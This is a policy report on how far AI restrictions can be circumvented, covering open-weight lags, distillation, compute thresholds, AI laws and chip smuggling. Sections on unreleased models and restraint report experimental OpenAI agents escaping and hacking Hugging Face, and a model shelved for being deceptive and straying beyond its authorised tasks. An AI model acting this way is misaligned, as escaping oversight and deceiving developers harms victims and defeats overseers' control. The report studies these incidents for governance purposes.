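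Most followers publish their weights, so the lag of open-weight models is a fair measure of how far behind followers are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day the public could use a closed model to the day the weights of a model with the same score came out. To compare models from different years, it uses an index designed to keep a common scale over time.

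| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The gap between open and closed models shows no steady trend. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which open models nearly catch up and then a new closed model pulls away, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fits that pattern. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that at its October launch the model scored 55 on another general index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By 3 December it was 93 days behind on Raschka's measure, and Claude Fable 5.2 led it 368 points to 337.

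Other measurements give longer lags. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model from June, performed about as well overall as a closed model from the previous December. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten months where they are private. Trailing developers probably tune their models to the public questions, so the shortest lags are likely to understate how far behind they are.

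All of these figures describe the past. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes how long ago the leaders were at a follower's current level from how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' current level. The second number matters more for a pause, and it is a forecast. The figures also exclude models that the leaders have not released, so followers may be further behind the best existing model than behind the best released one.

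### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training so that the open release would be less useful to hackers. In the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

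The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the model's improvement over K3. Skill at hacking seems to come largely from general skill at programming, which Moonshot did not want to remove. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker who found Kimi too weak could download that model instead. In this small example, Moonshot's restraint achieved little because DeepSeek did not share it.

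Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much a model can change after its first training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier K3 model with far more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from what succeeds. Anyone can download K3's weights and try the same training, though few could afford it on Moonshot's scale.

### How followers keep up with less compute

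Developers behind the leader are closer to it than one would expect from their budgets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If efficiency triples every year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training budget should need 2.1 years to match the leader's model, but the measured lags are only months long.

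Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, explains part of the difference. It gives a follower worked examples without repeating the trial and error the stronger model needed to learn to produce them. Training on about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) was enough to give smaller models much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability.

Distillation transfers only part of a model's ability. DeepSeek-R1 scores 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scores 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scores 33.8%. The smallest model comes much closer to R1 on a mathematics test, scoring 83.9% against 97.3%, so distillation can pass on a narrow skill far more easily than broad knowledge. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, which is less than the tenfold gap. If the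 reduction were fourfold, the expected delay would fall from 2.1 years to about ten months.

Followers also copy ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But leaders can copy too, especially from rivals who publish their weights, so Epoch AI doubts that copying favours followers much.

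American developers say much of the distillation is illicit. Early in 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, alleged that Moonshot had carried out "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Anthropic's Fable model, according to Forkast. Google has complained that an actor prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to work out how it reasons, Fast Company Middle East reports.

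Outsiders can check little of this because the accusers hold the account records. The amounts could matter. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as were needed to distil R1. The case about Fable is harder to judge. By Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about five weeks when Moonshot launched K3, so Fable's answers probably shaped only the last stage of K3's training.

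In its announcement of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot credits reinforcement learning for the gains over K3. This doesn't address the charge that K3 itself relied on distillation, but it fits Epoch AI's view that distillation cannot be the full explanation, because good reasoning usually also needs large-scale reinforcement learning. On the other hand, when the British and American testing institutes examined K3 in July, it was well behind the leading American models at developing exploits, and The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason.

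Leaders could make distillation harder by keeping their best models private or selling them only to customers they trust. Followers would then have to do more of the work themselves, and today's lags would be a poor guide to how long they would need to catch up.

### The cost of training and the cost of use

Better methods and cheaper chips both lower the cost of training a model to a fixed standard. Researchers measure the effect of methods alone by comparing the compute used to train older and newer models with equal test scores. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of this kind, a threefold yearly fall. The nearly fourfold fall that Pilz and colleagues report for an image classifier also includes cheaper hardware. If costs fell threefold each year, a training run that costs $140 million today would cost about $1.7 million in four years.

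Epoch AI finds that the price of using a model of a given standard falls much faster, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. It picks a score on a test, finds the price of the cheapest model that reaches it, and tracks how that price changes. The range is so wide because the rate depends on the test and the score. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, no other transformative technology has become cheaper this quickly.

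AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, the cost per task fell 45-fold, from $12.50 with Claude to $0.28 with DeepSeek, although DeepSeek did worse on long attacks.

The price of using a model can fall faster than the cost of training one, partly because a developer pays for a large model once and then distils it into small ones that are cheap to run. Competition also cuts profit margins. A limit on training therefore becomes less effective over years, while an attempt to keep a published capability expensive could fail within months.

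Running the best open-weight models still takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's weights fill 1.4 terabytes, so holding them in memory takes 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, slightly more than the 16 that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep unmonitored. But a user can rent that many by the hour, or wait for smaller models to catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Models can also already do a lot on a modest budget. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

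### Training spread over many sites

If developers could train a frontier model on small groups of chips scattered around the world, regulators looking for large data centres would miss them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists distributed training among the main threats to compute-based rules, and notes that a customer turned away by one cloud company could split the work among several others.

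The difficulty is communication, because the chips must repeatedly combine their updates during training. For a model with a trillion parameters, sending one full set of updates over a one-gigabit internet connection would take more than four hours, while chips in the same data centre do it in seconds. Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps between exchanges, which greatly reduces the traffic. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and each site still needs enough memory for its copy. Sixteen H100s could not hold a trillion parameters at ordinary precision.

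Large companies get round this by linking their own data centres with very fast cables, as Google did for its first Gemini Ultra model. That helps a leading developer that has run out of electricity at one site, but every site is still large and easy to see. Training over the ordinary internet has worked at a much smaller scale. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on computers in several countries with roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra took more than 15,000 times as much. To match 30,000 H100s with groups of 16, someone would have to coordinate 1,875 sites, even if no efficiency were lost.

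Reinforcement learning may be easier to distribute across scattered hardware, because much of the work consists of separate attempts at tasks, which machines can make without constant communication. Scattered hardware is therefore more likely to help people improve an already published model than to help them build a new leading one.

### Few leaders and many followers

The evidence supports the premise of many actors for some rules and contradicts it for others. A limit on the largest training runs has to bind about five companies, all American, and that number has barely changed even though the cost of competing has risen sharply. A ban on a capability that the leaders already have must also bind about ten followers in several countries. If each developer independently has a 5% yearly risk of breaching the rule, the chance of at least one breach in a year rises from 23% with five developers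 to 54% with fifteen. Once somebody has published the weights, there is no useful number of actors to put into this calculation.

The groups are also connected, which the count of fifteen developers doesn't show. Users get nearly all of their ability from whoever publishes weights, and a limit on the leaders would also slow the followers who distil and copy from them. But the followers have their own researchers and chips, and they are three to ten months behind, so a government would have little time to bring them under the same rule.

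## Whether companies exploit gaps in AI laws

Roughly fifteen developers can build models at or near the frontier, and most of them do business under some AI law. Their behaviour is the most direct evidence on circumvention, but there is little of it yet because California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and the European Commission could not fine a developer until that August. There is no public record of a regulator catching a company hiding a training run or misreporting its size. The disputes so far are mostly about what companies' published promises require. The most prominent incident of the year happened during testing, which the laws barely cover.

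### What training compute leaves out

A compute threshold works well only if training compute largely determines what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that nobody has shown models above 10^26 FLOP to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. California's first, unsuccessful bill used that figure as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

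In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. It does better the longer it reasons, but that computing happens after training, when somebody uses the model. Ansari found that the EU's threshold, the revoked American threshold and Britain's voluntary code all ignore it.

Later changes to a model are hard to count too. Developers once spent about 99% of a model's training compute on the first stage, so it hardly mattered how a law treated the rest. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025, observers put the later stages at 10 to 20% and expected the share to grow. A statute then has to specify whether the total includes the computing that generated artificial training data, or work that a developer had to repeat after a crash. If a model keeps learning while people use it, the statute also has to specify whether all of that use counts. Two states could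 decide these questions differently, so a model could be covered in one and exempt in the other.

Efficiency gains cause the clearest errors when models are regulated by training compute. Kimi K2.5 matches Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index, but its training compute was a little over half the EU's threshold, while Grok 4's was about fifty times the threshold. On compute alone, xAI must assess and reduce its model's systemic risks, while Moonshot has no such duty for Kimi K2.5, which is equally capable and can be downloaded by anybody. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is older and weaker than both, is above the threshold.

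The same can happen within one company. OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o3-mini was probably trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, but they don't know whether o1 was also below that threshold.

Moonshot had good commercial reasons to use little compute, so Kimi K2.5 looks more like a sign that the compute threshold is outdated than an attempt to avoid it. Still, a threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to respond with intrusive audits of how companies count compute. No company has publicly admitted to choosing a model's size to stay below a threshold, but an outsider would struggle to distinguish that motive from a wish to save money.

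### Models that nobody has released yet

In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments, and that it missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

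California's SB 53 did not cover the first rogue AI hacks. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the legislator behind the law, regards that as a mistake. Broadly, the law requires developers to report a loss of control that leads to injury or damage, but it does not require them to monitor their models for break-ins during training and testing.

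European law may have a similar gap. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. But Ansari cites legal work finding that the Act covers systems a company uses internally, with only narrow exceptions. Both readings can be right if a model that staff use every day counts as in service and a model in a test environment counts as research. However, developers often test a model by giving it real work, so the two uses could be hard to distinguish.

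This gap probably matters more than any quirk in how a law counts operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge while a model is still in training, when they are hardest to measure. A duty that starts at release comes too late to cover that period, and a company benefits from the gap simply by training a model before releasing it, as developers normally do.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to close a gap in SB 53. The company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, and to secure the whole process better. It had lobbied against the law the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told the reporter that such duties may be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from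 smaller competitors. OpenAI itself raised the burden on smaller companies in 2025, when it wrote to the governor that large firms can absorb compliance costs and "early-stage teams often cannot".

### Who signed the European code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is a voluntary guide to obeying the AI Act, published in July 2025. Companies that sign it can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. Companies that don't sign must prove it some other way. Applied to the five leading developers and the ten closest followers, the Commission's list of signatories looks like this:

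| | Signed in full | Signed the safety chapter only | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | xAI | Meta |
| Followers | Amazon, Mistral | None | Nvidia, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, ByteDance, Huawei |

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI on 18 July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. He also pointed to a petition in which 40 large businesses asked the EU to "stop the clock". Two weeks later, xAI agreed to sign the code's chapter on safety and security, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). xAI called the rest of the code "overreach", TechInformed reported.

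Refusing to sign does not exempt Meta or xAI from the Act. Publishing a model's weights would not exempt Meta either. The Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover models with systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The absence of Chinese companies from the code is a bigger problem. Seven of the ten followers are Chinese. None of the seven has signed, and most publish their models' weights. The Commission can fine companies that sell services in Europe, but a fine may be hard to collect from a developer with no European business to lose. The likely failure in this case is displacement, which the code does little to address.

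### What Brussels has done since August

Large companies were slow to cooperate while the Commission had no power to punish anyone. In March 2026, an official at its AI Office said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information, even in the training data summary that the Act already required (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

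The EU's access to models depended on developers' goodwill. OpenAI offered to let the Commission examine GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic was under pressure to open its Mythos model to EU institutions. It declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP), but offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, Agence Europe reported.

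The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies (GRIP, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*). Each was titled "Simple request for information", which may matter legally. Under a draft of this year's amendment to the Act, described by Agence Europe, companies had no duty to answer a "simple request" but risked a fine if they supplied distorted data. If the final law kept that rule, the first requests mainly tested whether companies would cooperate voluntarily.

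On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin writes that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

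EU officials said that both companies told them about the incidents before the public knew (Euronext), which is evidence against evasion. It is less clear how well the Commission would handle a company that kept quiet. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, roughly one for each company that received a request. The known steps so far are questions and warnings, with no fine.

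### The allegations against OpenAI in California

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while the government checks their claims. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors the industry, made the first public accusations that a company had broken its own safety framework, which the law requires it to follow.

The first dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026. OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk "high", and the company's framework called for extra safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s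 claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company admitted that its wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had backed SB 53, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, California's AI safety law, at least three times that year. In May, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework that the law requires, in which it promised to place every new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July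 and GPT-6 Astra in September without giving any of them a tier.

OpenAI said it was confident it complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. However, the Midas Project says the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the July attack had highlighted.

The Midas Project is a committed critic of OpenAI, which subpoenaed the group in 2025 during its lawsuit with Elon Musk (The Decoder). But anyone can check the September claim against published documents, and it seems factually strong. The attorney general would have to determine whether the missing tiers amount to a violation, and in February the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There has been no public ruling on either complaint. OpenAI would face a maximum penalty of $3 million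 for three violations.

The February dispute resembles avoidance, since OpenAI relied on a favourable reading of a rule it had written itself. The September allegation fits none of the usual categories. If it is correct, OpenAI left out something it had promised in public, without hiding the omission or arguing that the text allowed it. OpenAI has faced no consequences so far.

California has pursued the Hugging Face attack much harder. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations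 (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). If he can prove the stonewalling, it would be the closest thing yet to evasion by a frontier developer.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition law and a public-nuisance provision, both far older than SB 53. A developer that falls into a gap in an AI statute can therefore still face claims under general law. But general law mostly applies after the damage is done, so it offers little protection against a catastrophe.

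### Leaving a market or a country

Companies have sometimes withheld a product instead of changing it, as in two cases that were mainly about privacy law. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy in March 2023 after the country's data-protection authority intervened, and restored it about four weeks later with new privacy notices and age checks. In July 2024, Meta said it would keep its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, out of the EU because regulation there was unpredictable.

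A U.S. case is closer to the dangers of frontier models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, and access to it stopped temporarily after the federal government intervened. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) calls this a "federal suspension". The government did this without any statute that places safety duties on frontier developers.

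There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving abroad to escape an AI safety law. Moving would achieve little against laws such as New York's and the EU's, which apply wherever the developer trained the model. The developer would also have to give up customers in New York, California or Europe, who help pay for the next training run. A developer could avoid a cap on training, however, by training in a country without one, and could keep serving the same customers unless the rule also covered sales. The lack of documented moves is therefore weak evidence about how developers would respond to stricter rules.

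Withdrawing a model from one market also protects people there from only some harms. If Meta keeps a model out of Europe, Europeans cannot be misled when chatting with it, but someone elsewhere can still use it to attack a European hospital.

### Restraint that no law required

The strongest evidence that developers don't always take all the leeway they can get comes from OpenAI. In August, the company found that its forthcoming Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and it paused some internal work until it had better security. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

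OpenAI went further a month later and dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

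OpenAI was following its own standards, not a legal prohibition, and a $1 million fine would hardly have changed its decision. Other pressures may have, since California was already investigating the company and customers have little use for a model that deceives them. OpenAI also lost little, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Still, a company in a close race gave up a planned release, which we would not expect if the simplest version of the case against restrictions were right.

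The episode is less reassuring about the next one, because OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. It could also relax the standard if a competitor pulled ahead, which is when a legal duty would be most useful.

### Which remedies fit which failures

Ball (who has since joined OpenAI) and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. A company's duties would begin when its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set level. They would cover everything risky the company does, including how it guards its algorithms and watches for sabotage by its own staff. The proposal mainly addresses avoidance. Norland's Aster, for example, got around a limit by splitting one model's training into five runs. At $2 an hour for an H100, the computing costs about $5.6 billion in either one run or five, so a spending rule would cover Aster either way.

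Regulating companies also helps keep rules from becoming obsolete as models reason for longer and receive more of their training at later stages, and it can cover models before release. The American state laws already do this in part, by placing heavier duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Spending is a better measure than revenue, because a laboratory with rich investors can train a frontier model without having a product or earning anything. But a spending threshold set for the leading American companies would miss followers that spend less, such as MiniMax and Z.ai, which are among the developers most likely to publish their models' weights.

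A regulator can update an outdated compute threshold, but it has to choose between covering every model above a fixed level of capability and covering only the leading models, because a single threshold cannot do both. If training efficiency and the size of the largest training runs both tripled each year, the Commission would have to lower the EU's threshold from 10^25 FLOP to 3.7 × 10^23 over three years to keep covering models as capable as those at the threshold today. To keep covering only the leaders, it would have to raise the threshold to 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, over 700 times the lower figure.

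The Commission's power to designate individual models is more promising. Its guidance on AI agents says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive (European Commission), so it could in principle designate a model like Kimi K2.5. A panel of independent experts can prompt the Commission to act by issuing an alert, which requires a simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss models escaping control (European Commission). But designation depends on somebody noticing the model, which is easy once it has been released but difficult before then.

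Outside auditors make evasion harder, because a company has to deceive a second organisation as well as the regulator. They could also stop a milder kind of avoidance, in which a company interprets its own promises. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor with access to the tests could have ruled on whether it needed the extra safeguards. Auditors are less useful if the framework is weak, since a company that promises little can pass easily. Capacity is also short, and Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for outside evaluation and get fuller information about serious incidents.

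Embedded evaluators work inside a company and can examine models before release, the stage that current laws cover least. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

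Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank cannot remove its examiners, while these evaluators are there by invitation. A developer with something to hide could decline to invite any. The arrangement is a good sign about two companies, but a statute requiring such access would guard against evasion by all developers.

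Whistleblower protection is another inexpensive way to counter evasion. Mätzler says the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Whistleblowing works best against deliberate concealment, such as a secret training run. It is less useful for accidents, because employees can't report what they haven't noticed. OpenAI says it did not know what its agents were doing in July until the victim told it. For such accidents, OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor models during development would help more than any whistleblower protection.

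## How far export controls on AI chips have held

American export controls on AI chips are the largest real-world test of a restriction on AI so far. They have been in force since October 2022, and Chinese developers have badly wanted the chips the whole time. AI safety laws are too new to provide much evidence about circumvention.

Export controls are also an unusually hard test of whether restrictions can hold, because they bind sellers and shippers but not the final buyers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that selling a restricted chip inside China breaks no Chinese law. Dealers there have advertised openly. A treaty signed by China would at least give Chinese police a reason to stop them.

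### The rules from 2022 to December 2026

Early American controls covered chip-making equipment and particular companies, including Huawei from 2019. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of all chips above certain technical limits. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips, and in October 2023 the department tightened the limits to cover them. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has roughly 15% of the H100's raw speed, to fit the new rules. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s.

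In April 2025 the US Commerce Department stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by requiring a licence. The Trump administration reversed this three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). China, which by then had its own objections, restricted imports of the chip, and sales did not resume.

The next change concerned a much stronger chip, the H200, which is about as fast as the H100 and has more memory. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made it possible to export such chips to China under certain conditions. The rule requires sellers to show that the exports will not take factory capacity away from American customers. It also caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at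 half of what American customers receive. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

Few H200s reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), although he had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that China began admitting limited numbers in August under its own import licences. ByteDance and Tencent could each buy up to about 100,000 under their American licences,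 but most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China on 17 November, although the US government still allowed the sales (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). Its co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer suspected of diverting chips. Huang has since returned to the post and has long favoured looser controls, so the halt may not last.

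Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the administration. The Chip Security Act, which would make companies track their chips to combat smuggling, was not law as of 9 December. Accounts of its status differ because it has moved through Congress as part of the annual defence bill, which exists in several versions. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to add it and two other chip measures to that bill. The House had passed a version by October, when Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared it with the Senate committee's. The final text, released on 8 December, includes all three measures. The House had yet to vote on it, but The Business Times (2026), in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*,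 expected it to pass within days.

The other two measures are the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. According to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, the three together would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation after the H100 and H200) to China for 18 months, give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and push allies to restrict more chip-making equipment. Lawmakers took a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of last year's defence bill after Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support.

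### How much smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's, or roughly what xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

Every smuggled chip must be diverted from a lawful supply chain and then sold to a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the number of chips separately at each stage. To estimate diversion, it added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and then increased it to allow for undiscovered cases. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

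For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, and Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025. A dealer might sell between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then added a margin for buyers who don't use a dealer, and got a median of 700,000. The final figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the first, which rests on specific cases.

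The first method depends heavily on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has been detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, influenced by research on tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It gives the 90% range as 10–80% in its main text and 10–60% in a footnote. In a simplified version of the calculation, the alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If 80% of that is accurate, 226,000 remain, and dividing by the detection rate gives the total.

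| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,256,000 | 65% |
| 25% | 902,000 | 43% |
| 80% | 282,000 | 19% |

The last column assumes China obtained another 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production, a figure implied by Epoch AI's comparisons. The table leaves out the discounts that Epoch AI applies case by case, so it will not reproduce the median of 530,000. In the largest case, for instance, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the alleged shipments went to China.

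American investigators may know about anywhere from 10% to 80% of the smuggling of AI chips to China. If the share is 10%, smuggling is China's main source of compute and prosecutions have covered little of it. Epoch AI says the evidence doesn't show which figure is closer, though its count of dealers makes the extremes less likely.

Two earlier estimates are lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk started from their figure to estimate the number for 2025.

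| H100-equivalents smuggled | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Both years | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

The estimates differ more on how powerful the smuggled chips were than on how many there were. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each more than twice as powerful as an H100. All the intervals overlap, but ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS, so the overlap is weaker confirmation than it would be if the estimates were independent.

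### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

Two alleged schemes account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list, and no court has ruled on most of the claims about either scheme.

The first involves people connected to Supermicro, a Californian server manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips. One, a broker, pleaded guilty in October, another has pleaded not guilty, and the third is a fugitive. On 8 December the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against a fourth man, a Chinese electronics executive believed to be in China. Supermicro says it is cooperating and that the alleged conduct broke its rules. Prosecutors say the defendants misled the company about where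 the servers were going.

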